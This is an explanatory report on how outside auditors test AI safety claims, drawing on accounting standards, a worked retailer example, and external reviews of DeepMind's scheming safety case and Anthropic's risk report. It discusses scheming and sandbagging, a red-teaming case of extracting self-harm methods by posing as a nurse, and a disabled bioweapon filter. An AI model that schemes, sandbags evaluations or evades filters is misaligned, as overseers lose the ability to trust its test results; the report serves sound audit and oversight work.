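# How external auditors test claims that an AI system prevents harmful behaviour

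## What a safety claim is and what counts as evidence for it

An AI safety audit checks a company's claim that its AI system does not cause a particular harm. Companies claim, for example, that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon, that a coding agent stays inside the folders a user has opened, or that a customer-service program cannot spend money on its own. The auditor compares the claim with stated criteria, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion that customers, insurers and regulators can rely on without repeating the work.

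A *safety claim* is a statement that a named system, in a named setting, does not produce a named harmful output or action, or does so below a stated rate. A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent the harm, such as training the model to refuse, a filter on its outputs, a limit on its permissions or a person who must approve its actions. *Assurance* is how much confidence the audit's conclusion justifies. Much of this vocabulary comes from accounting, where outsiders have long had to decide whether to believe managers' figures about their own performance.

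### How an audit differs from an evaluation, a certificate and an internal review

People in the AI industry often call any test run by someone outside the company an "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable AI systems, distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit can use both, but it has to end in assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

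Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for self-harm methods and the chatbot refuses 994. This is an evaluation. An auditor must also judge whether the requests resemble what real users type, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether six failures are tolerable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, saying that tests produce observations under particular conditions, while auditors judge whether the evidence is adequate for its purpose and state the limits of that judgement.

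A certificate is a declaration that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed term. It often follows an audit, but it gives only the result and leaves out the auditor's reasoning. Its worth depends on what the standard covers. A company can hold a valid certificate for its risk-management procedures while its chatbot gives dangerous advice, because the standard does not cover what the chatbot says.

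In an internal review, a company checks itself. Its reviewers may know the system better than any outsider will, but they work for the organisation whose claim is in question. Accountants define assurance so that the checker is separate from the party responsible for what is being checked. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance about matters other than historical accounts, requires every engagement to have at least three parties: the party responsible for the subject, the practitioner who checks it, and the users who will rely on the result.

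ISAE 3000 also excludes "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, which are easy to mistake for audits. In these, the client and an outside firm agree on a list of steps, and the firm reports what it found without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the firm decides which procedures to perform and how many, and adds more if something looks wrong. Much paid red teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail) looks closer to agreed-upon procedures, at least where the AI company chooses the attacks and the time allowed.

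### From "our assistant is safe" to a claim that can fail

An invented company will serve as the running example. An online retailer operates a support agent, an AI program that chats with customers and can issue refunds. The retailer did not train the underlying model. It rents one from a large AI developer and adds a system prompt (standing written instructions), a filter that blocks certain outputs, and a connection to its payment system. The retailer's website describes the assistant as safe. When an insurer asks what that means, the retailer offers two claims:

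- **Claim A:** the agent never gives self-harm instructions.
- **Claim B:** the agent never pays out more than $500 without a person's approval.

These claims are better than "safe", but an auditor could not yet test either. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to establish what an audit of AI *robustness* should cover. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change. They define a robustness claim as one that identifies the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its test images contain a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test does not show that the classifier can handle blur or fog. By the same reasoning, a test in which customers ask openly for self-harm methods does not support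 a claim about customers who present the request as research for a novel.

This work concerns robustness, not harm itself, and nobody has yet tried its requirements in real audits, but the same structure can be used for claims about harm. A claim about harm to people must also specify the users and the period, because a teenager and a warehouse manager will make different requests of the agent, and the agent may change between July and September. The retailer's claims might then read as follows, with invented figures.

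| Element | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with its model version, system prompt and filter settings on file | Release 4.2, with its connection to the payment system |
| Users | All web-chat customers, in English and Spanish, including minors | All web-chat customers |
| Harm | A method of self-harm in enough detail to act on | More than $500 to one customer within 24 hours, as refund, credit or voucher, before a named employee approves it |
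| Permitted failure rate | Under 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations; under 1 in 200 deliberate attacks | None |
| Conditions | Ordinary traffic, and attacks of up to 50 messages | Ordinary traffic, attacks, and a breakdown of the approval service |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |

Claim A now uses rates instead of "never" because no finite number of good conversations could establish an absolute claim about a language model, and a single bad one would refute it. It needs two rates because ordinary customers and determined attackers are different populations. Claim B can remain absolute because ordinary software can enforce a payment limit. If the payment system rejects any transfer over the limit that lacks an approval record, it matters much less what the model tries to do. Claim B's wording also needs care, since three refunds of $200 in an afternoon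 would respect a limit of $500 per payment but defeat its purpose.

The claim also deliberately covers a past period, because ISAE 3000 practitioners expect less objective evidence when the subject lies in the future. Auditors can use the retailer's records to check much of what happened last quarter, but a claim about next quarter is partly a forecast.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text lists five characteristics that make criteria fit to audit against: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability means that different practitioners would measure the same thing in reasonably the same way. "Enough detail to act on" fails this test unless the retailer supplies a written scoring guide with examples, because two graders will otherwise disagree about the same conversation. Completeness and neutrality guard against claims drawn so narrowly that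 they are true but useless. Without them, a retailer whose filter works poorly in Spanish could pass by removing Spanish from the table.

A company cannot make a vague claim auditable by asking for a lighter audit, because under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low one.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

ISA 500 is the international standard on audit evidence. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), requires the auditor to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, an auditor learns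 little more from ten thousand refusals of the same clumsy request than from ten.

Relevance depends on the direction of the test. An accountant who suspects that a company has understated its debts looks at unpaid invoices and later payments, because the recorded debts won't show what was left out. Similarly, an auditor testing Claim B has to start from the money that left the retailer's account and check that each large payout was approved. An auditor who starts from the list of approved large payouts will find no exceptions, because a payout that skipped approval would not be on the list.

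For reliability IAASA gives a ranking, which auditors treat as a rule of thumb:

- Evidence from independent sources outside the company ranks above evidence from inside it.
- Inside evidence is stronger when the company has effective controls over how its staff prepare and keep it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly or by inference.
- Documents rank above oral statements, and a record written at the time ranks above a later recollection.
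- Originals rank above copies.

For claim B, payment records that come straight from the retailer's bank are better evidence than the retailer's own spreadsheet. Trying to make the agent pay $501 gives an auditor better evidence than asking an engineer whether it would. Inquiry may well uncover a problem, but under ISA 500 it is not ordinarily enough on its own to show that a control works or that no material error exists. Auditors also inspect records, observe staff at work, ask third parties for written confirmation, and carry out *re-performance*, which means independently repeating the company's own procedure.

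IAASA's text includes some of the exceptions to this ranking. An outside source may lack knowledge of the subject, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. An outside testing firm that does not know the slang teenagers use for self-harm could in good faith report finding no problems.

AI systems add a harder problem, because the most reliable evidence may not be the most relevant. An auditor's own attacks on a test copy of the support agent rank high for reliability. But claim A includes a rate for ordinary conversations, and the main evidence for that rate is the retailer's own log of what customers typed and what the agent answered. The log is inside evidence, so it ranks lower for reliability. Of the two, only the log covers ordinary conversations, so the auditor has to use it and check whether it is complete and accurate.

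Consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than each item does alone. When two sources conflict, the auditor must do more work to resolve the conflict. If management refuses to sign a statement the auditor has requested, the auditor may treat that refusal as evidence too.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these rules, is revising them. Its consultation opened on 5 August 2026 and closes on 15 December, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Under the proposals, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. Reliability would gain five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity,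 absence of bias and credibility. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it, so test results that a company hands over would not count until then. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027, and the present ISA 500 applies until the new one takes effect.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

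Accountants offer two levels of assurance, each with its own form of conclusion. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the agent made no payout above the limit without approval during the period." For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is wrong." The negative conclusion is weaker than a hurried reader may realise, because it depends heavily on how hard the practitioner looked. A limited-assurance report therefore includes a summary of the procedures.

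ISAE 3000 divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three components. For claim A, *inherent risk* is the chance that the rented model would produce self-harm instructions without safeguards. *Control risk* is the chance that the retailer's safeguards fail to stop them. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss that failure. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, and so has to test more thoroughly when inherent risk and control risk are high.

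Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test only selected items, every system of controls has limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text adds that the level of assurance ordinarily can't be expressed as a number. An auditor who reported "95 per cent assurance" that the support agent is safe would be claiming more precision than the accounting profession does.

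### Three kinds of access

What evidence an auditor can obtain depends on what the company opens up. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access:

- *Black-box access* lets the auditor send inputs to the system and observe its outputs.
- *White-box access* adds the inside of the model: its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its activations (the intermediate computations for a given input).
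- *Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model, including code, documentation, data and the company's internal test results. Following Brundage and colleagues, the term here also takes in interviews with staff.

Deeper access to the model is not always more useful. For claim B, white-box access would add little because the evidence is outside the model. The auditor needs the code that enforces the limit, the payment records and a conversation with the employees who approve payouts. For claim A, black-box testing provides much of the evidence, and white-box access could help if the model has a hidden behaviour that ordinary questions don't elicit. The retailer cannot grant that access itself, because the weights belong to its supplier.

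### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and method into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Readers can use these levels to judge how far to rely on an audit of a frontier AI company. A frontier company is one whose systems are within about a year of the most capable.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
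| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with some filters switchable; a few internal documents | Testing found no evidence that this system can reliably do the harmful thing | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that only skilled testers draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; sustained concealment; sophisticated fraud |
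| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

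The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can catch errors and sloppiness but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but called these estimates highly uncertain.

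The scale is a proposal and corresponds only loosely to accounting practice. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. The scale also rates whole companies, whereas a buyer often cares about one claim, and the level of assurance can differ between the two. An auditor with bank records and the payment code could reach a firm conclusion on claim B within weeks, while an AAL-2 engagement lasting months might leave claim A in doubt.

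The scale also leaves out firms like the retailer, which deploy someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. An auditor could use the levels for comparison when assessing the support agent, but could not award one as a grade.

### What "audit-ready" would mean for the retailer

A company is audit-ready when it can give an outsider the claim, the evidence and the access needed to check it, without having to reconstruct records afterwards. It also needs its own grounds for believing the claim. ISAE 3000 states that bringing in an auditor does not replace the responsible party's own process for getting its facts right, so a retailer that has never tested whether its AI agent gives self-harm instructions is not ready, even if it gives the auditor full access to its files.

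For claim A, the retailer would need to give the auditor the full wording from the table above, the scoring guide for "enough detail to act on", its conversation logs for July to September, its own test results with the failures left in, and a test copy of release 4.2 that matches what customers used. For claim B, it would need to provide the code that enforces the limit, the approval records with names and times, and permission for the auditor to obtain payment records directly from the bank. Both claims require a dated history of every change to the prompt, the filter, the model and the tools, since *configuration drift* (changes that make the deployed system differ from the audited one) can invalidate a sound conclusion. The auditor must also be free to choose which employees to interview.

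Some of this depends on the supplier. Practitioners' survey responses led Owotogbe and colleagues to add one requirement that had not come from the literature, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. The retailer would want a contract that requires the developer to give notice of changes to the rented model and to answer an auditor's questions about it.

The timing of an audit matters most when records may be deleted or overwritten. Electronic information may be irretrievable after a while, so auditors working under ISA 500 sometimes ask a client to keep files or schedule their work before the files are deleted. If the retailer overwrote its system prompt in August and kept no copy, an auditor who arrives in December may have no reliable way to find out which instructions the agent had in July.

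## Written records and what reviewers check in them

An auditor usually reads a company's records before testing its system. The records show what the company promised, which version it tested, what it knew about the remaining risks and who decided to launch. But the people who wrote the records had an interest in the outcome, so the auditor spends much of the time comparing the documents with each other.

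### The documents and the questions they answer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists common company documents with a test that an auditor could perform on each. The tests are offered only as illustrations for *internal audit*, a unit that checks the company from inside and reports to its board. An outsider with the same documents could perform them too, and several appear in the right-hand column here.

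| Document | Question | A check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | What did the company promise to do, and when would it stop? | Find a case in which the policy halted or changed a launch |
| System description | What exactly does the claim cover? | Compare it with the configuration that customers used |
| Risk assessment | Which harms did the company consider, and how serious did it think they were? | Draw up a separate list of routes to harm, then compare the two |
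| Safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) | Why does the company believe the claim? | Look for a step that the evidence does not support |
| Test protocols and raw results | What did the company try, and what happened each time? | Recount the failures and read the attacks that succeeded |
| Change history | What has changed since the tests? | Look for changes that nobody authorised or documented |
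| Launch approvals | Who accepted the remaining risk, and what did they know? | Look for launches that went ahead over an unresolved objection |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong? | Confirm that each incident led to a suitable response |

Auditors check whether the safety policy has ever affected a launch, because a company that applies a serious policy to a dozen launches will probably delay or alter at least one. If nobody can name a case, either every system was comfortably safe or the policy has no influence on decisions, and the auditor has to find out which.

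For launch approvals, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to read unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee, because these may show that someone objected and never got an answer. An approval form gives only the result of the discussion. For red-teaming reports, they suggest checking whether the company fixed the cause of a failure or only blocked the prompt that exposed it. If testers got self-harm methods out of the support agent by posing as nurses, and the retailer only blocked the word "nurse", another tester could get the same information by posing as a pharmacist.

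Gomez and colleagues also drafted a sample audit finding about a company that deleted key data on its ordinary schedule before investigating incidents, which left too little of each conversation in the logs to work out what had gone wrong. They rated the finding medium and suggested keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. The same gap would be more serious for the retailer's claim A, because reviewers can't judge whether an answer contained enough detail to act on if only its first line was kept.

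How much the auditor learns also depends on the type of source. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts information into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into routine practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings, and technical sources include logs, test results and the model itself. A review that uses only structural sources is cheap and puts few secrets at risk, but Homewood and colleagues warn that it gives limited assurance, because such documents are too general to reveal where practice has departed from the company's intentions. Procedural documents support firmer findings, but staff who expect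 reviewers to read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

One part of claim A is that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 200 deliberate attacks. Suppose the retailer supports this with a one-page summary reporting 3 failures in 1,000 attacks. The auditor asks for the file behind the summary, recounts, and finds 1,040 attacks, 40 of them without a grade. If the connection dropped during those 40, the failure rate is still 0.3 per cent and the claim holds. If all 40 were failures, the rate is 43 in 1,040, or about 4 per cent, roughly eight times the limit. The auditor can read the 40 transcripts to find out what happened.

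Reviewers next check whether the tested version matches the deployed one. The claim covers release 4.2, which went live on 1 July, but the test file is dated 12 June. If the change history shows that an engineer shortened the system prompt on 20 June, the results describe a system that customers never used. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the tested and deployed models cryptographically. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file does. The retailer could hash its own prompt and filter settings, but for the rented model it would need the developer's version number and some reason to trust it.

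Missing results are hard to find from the report alone, so the auditor compares it with the test plan. If the plan lists twelve methods of attack and the report covers nine, the auditor asks what happened to the other three. The company being audited may have run out of time, or it may have run the tests and left out unfavourable results. Invoices from outside testers can help, since a firm that billed for three rounds of attacks presumably delivered three sets of findings.

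Last, the auditor checks whether people followed the written procedure. Gomez and colleagues separate design effectiveness (whether a control would manage the risk if everyone carried it out) from operational effectiveness (whether it does so in practice). Suppose the retailer's policy requires the head of safety to read the test results before approving a release. The design is reasonable, but if her approval of release 4.2 is dated 30 June and the results reached her on 2 July, she approved it without reading them. The control failed in practice even if the results were good, because she would have approved the release whatever they showed.

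### Grading a company against its own policy

As of May 2025, Homewood and colleagues counted 12 frontier AI companies with a published *safety framework*, a policy for keeping the risk of catastrophe from a company's models acceptable. They distinguish two kinds of review, which a company can pass or fail independently. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company does what it promised in its framework, while in an adequacy review, the outsider checks whether those promises would be enough if kept.

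One of three proposed ways to judge compliance is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, for instance as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This costs little and outsiders can easily understand the result, but two reviewers may read a vague commitment differently.

A reviewer can instead work from a control framework, which breaks each commitment into specific measures. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example for the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after launch. Its five controls are a pair of named monitors, an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and notes any that the company has not carried out. Setting this up takes more resources, and rigid controls can make it harder for the company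 to respond to a new risk.

The remaining option is to grade the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale, where the third level is usually the target. If a company has promised to forecast dangerous capabilities, the lowest level means that it does little or no forecasting. The third level means that it forecasts consistently by a documented method and that managers use the forecasts in their decisions. Companies seldom use maturity scales to check compliance, and Homewood and colleagues think that creating one would probably be expensive.

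A short list of controls is probably the best choice for a firm like the retailer, because an auditor can test most of them in an afternoon. But all five controls in the mock example could be in place even if the safety case were wrong, and only a review of adequacy would catch that.

None of these methods works well on a promise that the company cannot break. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic commitment that the company "may" seek outside expert advice before final decisions. Anthropic complies with this whether or not it ever consults an expert. They suggest stating the conditions that would trigger a consultation. If a company hasn't done so, the reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine whether it complied.

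### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case puts the whole argument in one document, so reviewers can test it step by step. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published one for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need two abilities to do such harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the setting it runs in. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, and they concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

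In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the safety case's argument failed. They did this to offset the bias of people who have built a case and want it to succeed. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They read the public paper, Google DeepMind's safety framework and the model card (a short public description of the model). The company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise they worked independently of it.

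The reviewers first tried to establish the scope of the claim and could not. The documents did not make clear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a launch or had written it as research. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean one laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control over Search, Android and Gmail. The claim was stronger in the diagram of the argument, where the model "could not" cause the harm, than in the abstract, where it was "almost certainly incapable" of it.

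Barrett and colleagues then traced the steps to their evidence. One step was the claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Phuong and colleagues labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", which Barrett and colleagues traced to a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system made a mistake that required no stealth, and the ordinary checks did not stop it.

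The test results supported less than the argument needed. To weigh them, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim, this is the ratio

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*).

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is uninformative, however much of it there is. A model that cannot act stealthily will fail a stealth test, but a capable model might also fail by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. This possibility, which Google DeepMind had not ruled out, moves the ratio closer to 1. The reviewers did not calculate ratios for publication, because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they described the evidence as moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak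 support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Barrett and colleagues also found no sign of several records that engineers in aviation or nuclear power would normally supply with a safety case, including a log of hazards with causes and severity ratings, a numerical target for acceptable risk, a plan linking each safety requirement to a test, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Google DeepMind may have had some of these and not published them, so the findings do not show how careful the company was in private. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a launch decision, which is harsh if it was only ever research. They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for launching a model.

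The reviewers' recommendations to developers extend the document checklist. A company should state which decision the case supports, which version and setting it covers, which parts are weakest and what changes would invalidate it. For each test, it should supply the prompts, tools and pass marks, the reasons for those marks, and any measures against sandbagging. Reviewers who cannot use the system should at least get sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the company applied its controls in that setting. If a company has to withhold evidence, it should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The reviewers noticed many of the gaps on first reading, and in a closer exchange with Google DeepMind they could have asked for the missing material at once instead of spending weeks on substitutes.

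### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had more material when it reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Such automation could be dangerous if it greatly sped up work on AI or weapons.

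For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey with details of the follow-up. METR also used unpublished material from its March review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. That material included five passages missing from the public version and replies to more than two dozen questions.

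Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

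METR compared this sentence with the underlying record. Five of the 16 people had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

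Even fifteen clear answers would have been weak evidence, because the lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 in 100 would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 2 in 5, so the answers could not establish a "very low" risk. METR also objected to the survey's wording. Staff read that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was labelled as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, though it had received only summaries of them.

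The argument had other gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work elsewhere. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, and METR pointed out that AI progress could still speed up enormously if a model ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

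METR proposed an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, a larger sample, neutral wording and other indicators, such as how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient. It also expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which Anthropic had dropped when describing the improvements in the question. METR therefore issued an updated review that left out both issues but kept its objections to the argument.

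### Why a true conclusion can still fail review

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based that judgement largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without a credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

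The flaw in the method matters even though the conclusion was right. The months of public use came after launch, so they could not have justified it. Anthropic could also use the same method on its next model. If staff thought that model had a 40 per cent chance of replacing a junior researcher, the survey would produce the same reassuring result. A company with a poor method will be right for as long as its models happen to be harmless, and readers will not be able to tell from its reports when that changes.

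The retailer could be in the same position. Suppose no customer asked for more than $500 between July and September. Claim B would be true, and the bank records would confirm it, even if an engineer had switched off the approval check on the first day. An auditor could report that no payment broke the limit, but not that the control worked. An insurer setting next year's premium needs to know whether the control works.

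The missing answer also shows why auditors ask for raw records even when they have no reason to suspect dishonesty. Readers could not have noticed the discrepancy from the published sentence alone. It came to light because Anthropic answered METR's questions, and readers of other reports may not have such answers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, had not done so when the commentator Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

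### What European law requires companies to write down

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes some of these documents compulsory. Providers of systems that the law classes as high-risk must prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market and keep it up to date. The July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 11* allows smaller companies to use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the arrangements for human oversight, relevant changes over the system's life, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor can at least use the dates and versions to check whether the tests came before or after a change.

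Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the retailer rents, have separate duties. They must describe the model's design, training data and computing resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. If the law treats the model as a systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, they must also document their evaluations and, where applicable, their adversarial testing.

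The EU's code of practice gives these developers a more detailed way to comply. They can choose other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Basic model documentation falls under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. For models with systemic risk, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the contents of a Model Report, which a developer writes before release and sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It has to include:

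- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality.

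Updated reports also need a dated changelog. For serious incidents, developers have to record the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. At least every 12 months, they must assess whether they have followed their own safety framework and list and explain any departures from it.

These rules address several of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found, especially the failure to state when an argument expires. Random samples are useful because a company choosing its own examples would pick good ones. Five transcripts may expose a broken test or a careless grader, but they cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 200. Because the Model Report goes to the AI Office, a customer or insurer may never see it. Samwald and colleagues also state that following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

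### What documents cannot show

Even complete and honest records cannot show that a safeguard works. The retailer's records could show that it designed a filter, tested it in June and approved it before launch, but not that the filter was running on a given afternoon in August or that it caught what customers actually typed.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind, which The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filter's blocking and its logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anyone reading the paperwork would have found a description of a working filter and no incident reports to contradict it.

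To find out what had happened, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

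## Logs of what the system did and who decided what

An auditor has to look at logs to find out whether the retailer's filter was running on a given afternoon in August. Logs are dated entries that software or staff write as events happen.

### Two records called decision logs

People use the term "decision log" for two records. Software automatically writes the *system log*, which covers what customers typed, what the agent answered, which tools it called, and each time a safeguard blocked a message or raised an alarm. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as issue a refund. People write the *governance log*, which covers decisions to launch a release, change a prompt or switch off a safeguard. The retailer's system log might gain millions of entries in a quarter, and its governance log about thirty.

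An auditor often needs one log to make sense of the other. Suppose the filter blocked about 40 messages a day until 9 August, none for the next three days, and then 40 a day again. The system log alone wouldn't show whether the filter had crashed or someone had turned it off. If a manager recorded in the governance log that she suspended the filter because it was blocking ordinary refund requests, the auditor knows the cause and can ask whether she had the authority. If there is no entry, either someone turned the filter off without recording it or the filter failed and nobody recorded the failure.

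### What each entry needs

Someone who was not there should be able to reconstruct an event from the log entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents with powerful permissions, lists the fields that entries should contain under compliance guidance: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of any policy check, and a timestamp that nobody can change unnoticed. Software should also write each entry when the event happens, because an account assembled at the end of a task may leave out steps.

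These fields are not quite enough for claim B. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) also asks for the action's *arguments*, the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the amount. Without them, an approval for $600 could appear to cover a payment of $6,000. Zhao also asks for a *correlation identifier*, a reference number that appears in every log of the same event, so that an auditor can match the agent's request to the approval and the payment.

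The retailer's entries might look like this.

| Field | System log: a refund | Governance log: a filter change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request, approval and payment, each to the second | Decision, start of the change, planned end |
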